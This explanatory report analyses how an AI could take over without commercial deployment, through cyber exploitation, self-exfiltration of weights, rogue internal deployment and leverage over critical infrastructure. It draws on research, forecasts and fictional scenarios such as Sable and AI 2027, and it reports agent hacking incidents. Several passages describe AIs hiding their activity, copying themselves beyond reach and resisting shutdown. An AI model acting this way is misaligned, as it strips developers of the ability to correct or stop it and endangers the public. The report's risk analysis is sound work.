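# AI takeover without commercial deployment: cyber exploitation, self-exfiltration and manipulation of critical systems

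## What is a takeover route that needs no customers?

An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes. Researchers have described two broad ways it could happen. In the economic-dependence route, people hand AI so much work and authority that they can no longer take it back. In the capability route, an AI gains control through its own abilities, especially its skill with computers, and nobody needs to have bought it or come to rely on it. Such an AI might have millions of users, or it might never have left the company that trained it.

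In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales uses "takeover" only when AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. A break-in at one company is not a takeover in this sense, though it could be a step towards one. Bales distinguishes several things that disempowerment might mean. AI systems might hold illegitimate power over what people do (domination), or take away people's capacity to find food and shelter and build decent lives (incapacitation). Humanity as a species might also lose its say in the decisions that shape civilisation (disenfranchisement), which comes closest to losing control of the future. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such power is speculative.

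Loss of control is a wider term than takeover. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses it for a hypothetical state in which an AI has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo the results. A model that had copied itself to a rented server might fit that description even if it did not govern anyone.

Takeover also differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI to do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause and separates misuse from misalignment, in which the AI itself pursues something people did not intend. The capability route belongs under misalignment, but the two categories can overlap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that someone could deliberately design or instruct an AI to undermine human control.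 Such an attempt would begin as misuse and, if it worked, could end with the AI in control.

A model that deletes a company's records because it misread an instruction has caused an accident. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) excludes accidents from autonomous misbehaviour, in which a model intentionally pursues goals contrary to its developer's. Accidents can still make a takeover easier, and Grey and Segerie class them as an amplifier of other risks. For example, a misconfigured test environment becomes dangerous once a model has a reason to leave it.

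The usual argument that an AI might seek power starts from misalignment, a tendency to use abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Training can cause this by teaching the wrong lesson. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The next step in the argument is that power helps with almost any goal. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful both for curing a disease and for raising a test score, so a capable system with either aim might pursue them as means. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list self-preservation and acquiring resources among these "instrumental" goals. Bales sets out a version of the argument but is sceptical of parts of it, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. The question here is only whether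 an AI that tried to take over could succeed.

### The basic terms

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it use tools. It can run commands, open web pages, create files and pass work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Nearly everything below concerns agents, because a model that can only produce text has to act through whoever reads its output.

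Model weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a trained model's neural network. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Because weights are data, they can be copied elsewhere while the original stays in place.

A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment in which developers let an agent act. They restrict what the agent can access outside it, for instance by cutting off the internet or limiting which files it can open.

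An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that an attacker uses to take advantage of a software flaw, for example to gain access to a machine. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so called because they have had zero days to do so. Much of everyday computer security consists of installing fixes, but no fix exists yet for a zero-day.

Testers measure attack skills in two main settings. In capture-the-flag tests, which come from security training, the agent has to get past a defence and find a hidden piece of information, so success is easy to score. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the agent has to string many steps together, as an intruder in a real organisation would. Ranges are more realistic than capture-the-flag tests, but they may lack the human monitoring that real networks often have.

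### From training to sale

Developers begin with pre-training. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights so that it learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. At this stage the model normally has no tools and nothing to act on.

A model can first act on computers during post-training, when developers refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for desirable outputs. To become good at computer work, the model has to practise it. It writes code or issues commands, the training software runs them, and the outcome determines the reward. This normally happens inside a sandbox, well before there is a product to sell. Things have already gone wrong at this stage. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, and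 its account also mentions earlier incidents from training.

Internal testing overlaps with training because developers go back and forth between the two. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, give the model tools and measure what it can do with them, including how well it attacks computers. Here too the model acts on machines, sometimes with fewer restraints than any customer's version would have. Testers may use a "helpful-only" variant without the usual safeguards to see the full extent of an ability. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic did this in some tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

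The developer then puts the model to work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. This is the most important stage before sale because the model now does real work on real systems. It also often has access that a customer's chatbot lacks. According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models and the employees who use them often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls, the company's code and the model weights.

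The length of this stage varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI may have been using it for longer. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, giving access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic said it did not plan a general commercial release, because the model could find and exploit zero-days by itself and wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. A developer can therefore keep using a model that it considers too capable to sell.

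METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to rise substantially within months.

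Commercial deployment, the sale or release of the model to outside customers, comes last, and some models may never reach it. Stix and colleagues think it likely that a growing number of advanced systems will serve only their developers, possibly for their whole working life. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public deployment. Such a model could speed up its owner's research, and selling it would let rivals try to copy its abilities by training on its outputs. Commercial pressure, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting all make it harder to keep a model private. The sample is small, and the question covered only one kind of model. A company can also do both,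 as one interviewee suggested, by selling a weaker version and keeping the full one. Customers would then not get the system that matters most for the capability route, and the outside testing that comes with a product launch might never reach it.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: the AI has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it in an environment that offers access and opportunity. The third condition can be met without customers, because a developer's own use of a model is already a deployment. It also covers settings where systems "have or can gain" access, so a sufficiently skilled AI might break into systems that nobody had given it permission to use. The capability route depends mainly on how much access an AI can gain this way.

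### Three pathways

Cyber exploitation means that an AI finds flaws in computer systems and uses them to get into machines it has no permission to use. It could gain information, money, computing power, or control of whatever the machines run. The AI needs no customers for this, only a connection to the outside, which its developer may have provided or which it may have found through a gap in its sandbox. One flaw in a widely used program may open a great many machines at once. However, an intruder gets only what those machines hold and keeps access only until their owners notice.

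Self-exfiltration means that an AI copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. The developer's staff can retrain, restrict or turn off a misbehaving model inside the company, but they can't do this to a copy elsewhere. Autonomous replication is researchers' term for an AI obtaining the computing power to run copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. An AI could be capable of self-exfiltration but not autonomous replication. An AI could also escape oversight without leaving, through a rogue deployment on the developer's own chips, where it would have better hardware but be more likely to be discovered.

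Manipulation of critical systems means that an AI interferes with or takes control of systems whose failure endangers many people, such as power, water, communications, finance and military command. It might do so by technical means, or by deceiving or persuading the people who operate them. The purpose would be to gain leverage, for example by threatening to switch off a city's electricity. However, being able to black out a region does not make an attacker able to run its grid, let alone direct the people who live there.

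Each of these could happen without the others. An agent can break into outside computers while its weights stay where they are. A model with legitimate access to its own weights might copy them without exploiting any flaw. And an AI may be able to reach a critical system without breaking in, because some developers own such systems. Bengio and colleagues count cloud computing platforms among critical environments, and Google both trains leading models and runs one of these platforms. But none of these events is itself a takeover. Defenders can remove intruders, copied weights do nothing without hardware to run on, and engineers can restore power after a blackout.

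The pathways are more serious in combination because each can supply what another lacks. A break-in could give an AI access to weights it could not otherwise copy. The developer could not shut down copies running elsewhere, and those copies could attack other systems. If the AI controlled critical systems, governments might hesitate to hunt the copies down. The steps could happen in a different order, and an AI that already had access to its weights could skip the break-in.

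A chain of this kind also fails if any one step fails. If a plan needs three steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the whole plan works one time in eight. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, because a model skilled enough to manage one is probably better than average at the next. An AI that can try again after a failure also has much better odds than one with a single attempt, but a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then change the systems before the next one.

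## How does it differ from takeover through economic dependence?

In takeover through economic dependence, people hand responsibilities over to AI because they benefit from doing so, so there is no break-in for defenders to notice. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but the danger comes from their combined effect.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave an early account of this route. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the usual image of a malicious AI surprising its creators was probably wrong, and described a slow loss of control that might end in a sudden collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) went further and argued that humanity could lose control permanently even if no AI ever sought power.

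### How people could hand over control

Economic dependence begins with the adoption of AI, which competition drives. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI systems decide. Human experts need years of training, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power to run it. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, and that few comparable costs apply to AI. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments, especially in military matters.

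Adoption turns into reliance when people can no longer check the work themselves. Christiano starts from the fact that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't learn that way whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. Institutions that rely on AI would therefore get better at hitting targets that only stand in for what people care about. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. At first people would notice such problems and choose better targets. But as the systems grew more complex, this would become too hard for unaided humans, so they would give that job to AI too, and it would again pursue something measurable.

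Skills could start to disappear before AI can do the work well. If people expect AI to take over a job in a few years, companies have less reason to train workers for it now, and students have less reason to learn it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". The resulting shortage of skilled workers makes the switch to AI more necessary, so the expectation is partly self-fulfilling.

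People would lose leverage too, which is Kulveit and colleagues' central argument. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Economies have served people fairly well partly because they have needed people's work and spending. Governments have likewise needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, which leaves them freer to ignore their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that live on AI profits. A government with automated forces would also not have to worry about soldiers and police officers refusing orders. People might still vote, and might even be richer, but they could put little pressure on the state by withholding their work or taxes.

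By then, reversing course would be hard, because the institutions people might use to fix one problem would have problems of their own. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens could buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work. Limits on AI also create an incentive to evade them, which grows with the money they cost, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard most such limits as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

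Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only because good behaviour earns them more of it. They would be useful for a while, but society would eventually rely on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from a breakdown than from cooperation, and a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could start one. The breakdown could also happen quietly. Military leaders might issue an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and then find that whatever they use to respond fails in the same way.

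*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) treats the "systemic disempowerment" of humanity as a separate worry from AI takeover. Only the second ending is a takeover in this narrow sense, since nobody has to seize power in Kulveit and colleagues' account. This report counts both endings as economic dependence, because in both the AI systems get their power from people who chose to give it to them.

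The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would go along with a gradual takeover. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, and that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People also respond to what they expect a technology to do, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and so bring it down. Expecting to lose control could therefore cause mass movements or major conflict long before anyone had lost it. This criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and cultural resistance and explain why they expect competition to wear both down. Still, a takeover that needs millions of people to cooperate over many years gives them many chances to object, and it's hard to be confident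 that all their objections would fail.

### Stories in which the AI acts sooner

The best-known story of the other kind comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, a fictional company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable, which forms a plan to escape human control during an overnight test. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies on their networks start working together. Sable gets its weights out of Galvanic, runs unmonitored, and gathers money and human helpers. It later causes a plague, during which people give Sable the world's AI chips in the hope of a cure and let machines replace the dead workers. About three years after leaving the lab, Sable becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any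 human, and humanity does not survive.

The Sable scenario only partly fits the capability route. Sable makes its plan before release but escapes only after the sale, and it later benefits from the kind of reliance that both Christiano and Kulveit et al. describe. Unlike in their accounts, Sable creates the emergency that makes people rely on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the sale is essential. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have gone straight from the lab to superintelligence. That version needs no customers, but the AI would have to be much more capable, because it would lack the first footholds that Sable gets from companies that paid to install it.

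Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the plot as a forecast either. They write in *Resources for Part II* that a scenario becomes very unlikely after only a few specific choices, even if each seems plausible. They claim that many different paths lead to the same outcome. The story can illustrate that claim, but it can't show how many paths there are or how often they succeed.

In another published vignette, a government uses a model to attack one clearly defined target. Training for this job leaves the model with a drive to obtain computing power and copy itself. In some copies the restriction to the original target fails, and these spread to a large fraction of the world's computers and phones. People permanently lose the use of digital devices. The government deliberately put the AI to use, but nobody had sold it to the public or come to rely on it. The ending also differs in kind from Sable's,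 because the AI would have wrecked something people need but would not be governing them. Whether it controlled humanity's future would depend on how well people could live without computers.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that falls between the two routes. It begins inside a fictional developer, OpenBrain, which keeps its best models for its own use. AI agents take over most of the company's research and make it ten times faster, which leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Meanwhile, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the US government pulls AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors, and China steals the weights of the leading American model.

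Up to this point, nobody outside OpenBrain needs to have bought the dangerous model. In the "slowdown" ending, as the AI Futures Project recalls in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. In the "race" ending, the company releases its misaligned AI for the usual commercial reasons, and people gradually hand it control of the economy because this makes economic sense. The AI in that ending gains its abilities through internal deployment, but it gets most of its power by being useful to others.

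Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, compares the two stories in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* and finds the hacking and the plague in Sable's unnecessary. He argues that storytellers once had to invent ways for an AI to get access to the internet or to factories, because people said nobody would be foolish enough to grant it. Now investors will compete to build the factories. He also objects that Sable becomes dangerous through a new technique that suddenly makes it much smarter, an extra assumption that he thinks the book does not justify.

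The first of these objections is serious for the capability route. If an AI could gain power by being helpful and waiting, a break-in would be a needless risk. But waiting is also risky, because the developer might retrain the AI, replace it, or discover what it is doing, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending. Another company's AI might also overtake it. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. An AI that its developer never plans to release may also have no customers to wait for.

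Which kind of takeover is more likely therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Christiano says that the slow story assumes "reasonably broad deployment", which becomes less likely the faster progress gets. If progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotype, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI lab instead of across the world. Economic dependence takes time to build up, so a very capable AI might exist before the economy depends on AI enough for that kind of takeover.

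### The routes side by side

The table describes each route in its purest form. Sable and Agent-4 both combine elements of the two columns.

| | Economic-dependence route | Capability route |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must obtain, and from whom | Work, money and authority, from companies, governments and consumers who choose to hand them over | Access, computing power and leverage, from owners who have not agreed to it |
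| When it could happen | After release, once use is widespread | During training, testing or internal deployment, or at any time after release |
| What outsiders would see beforehand | A falling share of income going to workers, more decisions made by AI, fewer people able to do the work | Possibly nothing; perhaps published test results, a leak or a smaller incident |
| Who could refuse | Buyers, workers, voters and governments, though each pays a price for refusing alone | The developer, and any government with authority over it; after an escape, only those able to fight back |
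| Which safeguards apply | Human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue, support for human skills, international agreements | Limits on training, alignment, monitoring, secure sandboxes and weights, rules on internal use, better security at likely targets |

A statistics office could measure most of the signs in the left-hand column. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from that of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Warning signs of the capability route would mostly be in a developer's internal records, so outsiders would have to rely on the developer to look for them and report what it found.

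One company's refusal can also achieve more when takeover doesn't depend on commercial deployment. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Galvanic could have declined to connect so many chips, or shut Sable down at the first warning signs. Galvanic alone could have prevented the takeover, at least until another company built something similar, but its carelessness was also enough to allow it. Under economic dependence, a single buyer can do little by refusing, because competitors will carry on. However, no single buyer's mistake is enough to cause a takeover, and people can learn from the early failures.

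*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws a related contrast between "sudden" and "gradual" loss of control. In sudden loss of control, one highly capable AI carries out a plan, and most of the safeguards come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. In gradual loss of control, many systems interact in ways that nobody designed. This is difficult to prevent early because it is caused by generally capable AI, which most people want. Safeguards then have to come later, in how society uses AI and provides for people whose work AI has replaced.

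This is useful, but it divides the safeguards too neatly, because later defences also matter for the capability route. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest, in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, that a great effort to secure the internet could make the world somewhat safer from a rogue AI.

Speed is also a poor way to tell the routes apart, because either could be fast or slow. They differ in how the AI gets its power. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion. Automated trading had taken years to spread, but the failure took minutes. Christiano's second ending also has a slow build-up and a sudden failure. Sable follows something close to the capability route, but takes years.

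### Do the routes really come apart?

One objection is that every takeover route depends on customers, because few investors would fund the training of a leading model unless they expected somebody to pay for the results. If nobody wanted AI, nobody would build one capable of taking over.

The AI industry depends on customers, but a particular model need not have any. Revenue from older models, investors who expect later profits, or a government can pay for a new model that stays inside the company. Once that model exists, the money has been spent, so a customer who cancels a subscription takes no power away from an AI that has broken into other people's computers. Customers may contribute to both routes, but takeover through economic dependence still needs them at the end, so each cancellation takes back a small part of the AI's power.

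A second objection is that the access people give an AI makes further access easier to seize. An agent that manages a company's computers already has passwords that an outside attacker would need to steal, so an attack that would otherwise take three difficult steps might take only one. Widespread use would also make the AI harder to turn off, because hospitals and banks might stop working along with it.

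Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems "have acquired or could independently acquire" enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control. They deliberately define this state to include both AI systems that have been given such access and those that could get it for themselves. Loss of control would then require only a catalyst, which could be misalignment or a malfunction in an AI with no bad aims.

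Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues treat three features of an AI's surroundings as most important in their analysis. These are its deployment context (what it is for and where it works), its affordances (its means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection) and its permissions (what its operators authorise it to do with those means). They recommend giving an AI only the affordances and permissions that its task requires, and warn that a future AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more. It would be hard to say whether the AI had been given this extra access or had taken it, because the user would have agreed to it, but only after being deceived.

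Their list of high-stakes contexts includes AI research and development, alongside the military and critical national infrastructure, so a state of vulnerability could arise inside a single developer. This makes Christiano's remark about the same problems occurring within a lab more concrete. A developer might let its model write the code, run the experiments and check the next model for safety, until its staff could no longer follow the work or do it without help. The developer would then depend on the model, with the same loss of skill and leverage, even if the model had no customers. A takeover that began this way would not involve commercial deployment, but it would not be a pure case of the capability route either.

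Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society could avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, since malfunctions would remain possible even if someone solved alignment. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no probabilities for particular scenarios. It also covers outcomes ranging from very damaging but containable events to human extinction. They leave gradual disempowerment out of their classification because they consider it too uncertain. Their concept is therefore more useful for showing that the two kinds of access can lead to the same danger than for estimating how likely either is.

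Giving an AI fewer permissions directly reduces the power it can gain through economic dependence, but the effect on the capability route is less certain. An AI with fewer permissions has more barriers to break through, and may fail or get caught. But permissions restrain an AI only as long as it follows them or can't get around them. Physically removing an affordance, for instance by disconnecting a machine from every network, is a stronger measure, though it makes the AI less useful.

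The two routes also differ in the role of the AI's aims. Economic dependence could disempower people even if every AI system did what its user asked, because the harm would come from the combined effect of everyone's choices. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. The capability route requires an AI that tries to gain control, so reliable alignment would remove most of that danger, leaving deliberate misuse and malfunctions.

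The capability route also requires a more capable AI. For economic dependence, AI only has to be good and cheap enough for people to prefer it to human workers, and Kulveit and colleagues assume no sudden jump in what it can do. An AI that nobody outside its developer uses has to obtain for itself everything that users would have given it, including money, machines and people willing to act on its behalf. However, this route assumes less about how society will behave.

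## Why might capability alone be enough?

The argument for the capability route has five premises:

1. An AI can become dangerously skilled before its developer sells it widely, or without any sale at all.
2. With that skill, it can get access that nobody granted.
3. It can turn this access into lasting resources, such as money, computing power and copies that its developer can't shut down.
4. Those resources can grow until they outmatch anything human society can bring against them.
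5. All of this can happen before people stop it.

The following sections test each premise in turn. If all the premises are true, an AI could take over, but it doesn't follow that any AI would try. If any premise is false, the argument fails, although a weaker conclusion might still hold. For example, an AI that broke into many computers but never outmatched human society could still do great damage.

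Testers can measure an AI's skill and, to some extent, what it breaks into. The claim that an AI could outmatch human society rests much more on reasoning and some rough arithmetic, because nobody can run a trial of it.

### Strength in numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. "Defeat" here means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Karnofsky sets aside why AIs would want to do this and asks who would win if developers, for some odd reason, kept building AIs that had human-like research and planning abilities and worked together against humanity.

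Earlier writers usually answered this question by imagining a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, described an AI with overwhelming skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. Karnofsky thinks such an AI would be dangerous, but that a takeover might not require one. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained a human-level AI already has the means to run a very large number of copies.

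Karnofsky takes the figures from "biological anchors", a framework in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train and run transformative AI. In the example, the first human-level AI appears around 2036 and can do anything that a person working remotely could do. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations (strictly, floating-point operations, or FLOP). Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the running time that the training budget would have bought:

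10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. The developer could run one copy for 300 million years or, more usefully, 300 million copies for one year.

That would be about 6% of the world's working-age population of roughly 5 billion, and over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the developer's chips needed a year to do 10³⁰ calculations, they could run about 300 million copies at once. Chips that needed only three months would be four times as powerful in total and could run more than a billion.

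Karnofsky treats this as a starting point. The copies might have the skills of scientists, software engineers or financial traders. They could earn money to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. A larger population would do both faster. Karnofsky thinks their "virtual economy" might eventually equal or overtake the human one.

Karnofsky doubts that turning off the servers would protect people for long, though he agrees that it would make things harder for the AIs. In his scenario, the AIs would look for places safe from shutdown, perhaps with the help of human allies who officially owned the property, and would build up their strength there. He offers these details only as examples of his general argument that a hostile population of this size would be a problem for civilisation whatever it did first.

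In the main version of Karnofsky's story, companies have already put AI to work throughout the economy, possibly including weapons. That version is much closer to economic dependence, and Karnofsky cites Christiano's account of it. An appendix considers the capability route, in a world where people have cautiously kept human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computing power. Karnofsky thinks this world might be more dangerous in many ways, because an AI that got loose would find plenty of hardware and little competition for it. The researcher Carl Shulman calls the situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers to run a few copies of itself might then be able to grow, so using AI sparingly would not be enough to prevent a takeover.

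Several of Karnofsky's assumptions look different four years later, most importantly the training budget. At 2021 prices, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ calculations, so 10³⁰ would have cost $10 trillion, around a tenth of the world's annual output. Developers have reached today's abilities with far less. Karnofsky notes that a date later than 2036 would mean more copies, and by the same reasoning an earlier date would probably mean fewer. If a human-level AI were trained with 10²⁷ calculations and needed the same computation to run, its developer could run only about 300,000 copies for a year, which is the workforce of a very large company but far below 6% of the world's workers.

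Many models now also need more computing power to run because they do a lot of reasoning before they answer, so a given amount of hardware supports fewer copies at full capability. A developer's chips are also unlikely to be idle once training ends. The developer will want them for customers, experiments and training the next model, so unauthorised copies would have to displace other work or hide among it.

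Karnofsky also assumed, for simplicity, that human-level AI would arrive as a single system. In practice, models have become very good at some tasks while remaining poor at others. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* later extended the framework behind Karnofsky's figures to include the work that AI systems do before they reach human level. It starts from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and estimates that training human-level AI would take 10,000 times as much "effective" computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. People would therefore have some experience of partly capable AI first, although those systems' research would also make human-level AI arrive sooner.

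The number of copies matters less when an AI's abilities are uneven. An AI might be excellent at breaking into computers well before it could run a business, and a few thousand copies of it could be more dangerous than millions of average office workers. But it might also be bad at the things it needed to do after the break-in, such as handling money or dealing with people.

The size of the population is also a poor guide to what it could achieve. A manager who received a million new employees would have to work out what they should do, who should supervise them and how to stop them from duplicating each other's work. Research may be easier to divide up than most office work, but an invention makes little money until somebody has manufactured it, tested it, got it approved and found buyers. This takes time, and competitors would lobby against the company throughout.

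Karnofsky says little about rival governments either. A state that expected another country to reach human-level AI first might see this as a threat to its existence and steal the technology or attack the project. A government that got there first might use its chips for weapons and surveillance instead of running hundreds of millions of digital researchers. These objections make the figure of 300 million doubtful, but they weaken the conclusion less. A takeover might need far fewer copies, and a government that guarded its AI project against foreign attack could make the project harder for anyone to shut down.

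Coordination among AIs is a bigger gap in the argument, because Karnofsky assumes it from the start. Karnofsky rejects the suggestion that many companies and countries with their own AIs would keep one another in check, on the grounds that the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans is what matters. This is true only if the AIs are on the same side. If some of them reliably helped people, the others would face opponents with the same skills and a legal right to the hardware.

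### Would the economy change first?

If AI had to transform the economy before it could take over, everyone would see the change coming, so the capability route would be much less likely to surprise people. It would also be hard to separate from economic dependence. A long-running argument about growth therefore matters to whether capability alone could be enough.

Christiano predicted in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is still enormously valuable. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then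 six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much for an AI that could only transform it. The most dangerous systems would therefore arrive in a world that earlier systems had already changed.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. Kokotajlo is more concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both rapid growth and the point of no return, but the two might come from different abilities, which might take different amounts of time to have their effects. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together therefore needs to explain why the abilities and the delays should match.

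Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return might come before AI speeds up the whole economy. For that speedup, AI must do a great many jobs more cheaply than people can, but a single AI advising a political faction could be worth having even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Growth also requires new products and factories, and a political or military struggle can be over before they are built. During a cold war, governments might hoard their best AI, so most of the world's advanced research would never be for sale.

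An AI might also need much less than an army. Kokotajlo argues that it would only have to neutralise its opposition, which in 2020 consisted mainly of a small group of researchers writing blog posts. If officials could be persuaded to go on ignoring them, delay would favour the AI. This would be a point of no return, but the takeover itself could still be years away, and something unexpected might go wrong for the AI before it had decisive control.

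Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay replied that growth was already accelerating by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP, but thought that most of the essay's points still held. The comparison is also imperfect because European conquerors arrived in person, often with local allies and with diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily, and says that the arguments as a whole are not conclusive, since the point of no return could also come years after growth takes off. The arguments are still enough to show that the absence of faster economic growth does not guarantee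 safety.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in an online discussion that began with Yudkowsky's comments on *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until the world suddenly ended, partly because he thought regulation would delay most of what a moderately capable AI could offer. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but may wait years for permission to sell it. Similarly, a company might build an AI that can drive a car safely, and the world might end before regulators approved the car.

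Yudkowsky also thought that a small improvement in an AI could make an enormous difference to its effects. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, but keeps growing if they lead to 1,001. An AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold. The need for secrecy could also make an AI's behaviour change suddenly, even if its abilities improved smoothly. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would have good reason to do nothing suspicious until it was certain it could hide everything.

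Yudkowsky expected the fatal system to be a research project, because prototypes would be far more advanced than anything a company was ready to sell. He thought its makers would probably plan to sell it, but that the disaster would happen before they could.

Christiano replied, "I don't really buy the 'weird powerful prototype'", arguing that earlier systems would have been able to do almost anything such a prototype could do. If the prototype could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month and would have started the explosion first. Christiano also argued that AI would take over AI research from humans when it was about as fast as they were, so the handover would not cause a sudden jump in speed. Christiano saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surprised many people by beating top human Go players, as what happens when a large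 laboratory enters a field that had mostly belonged to individual programmers. Companies would be spending too much on advanced AI for anyone to find such easy gains there.

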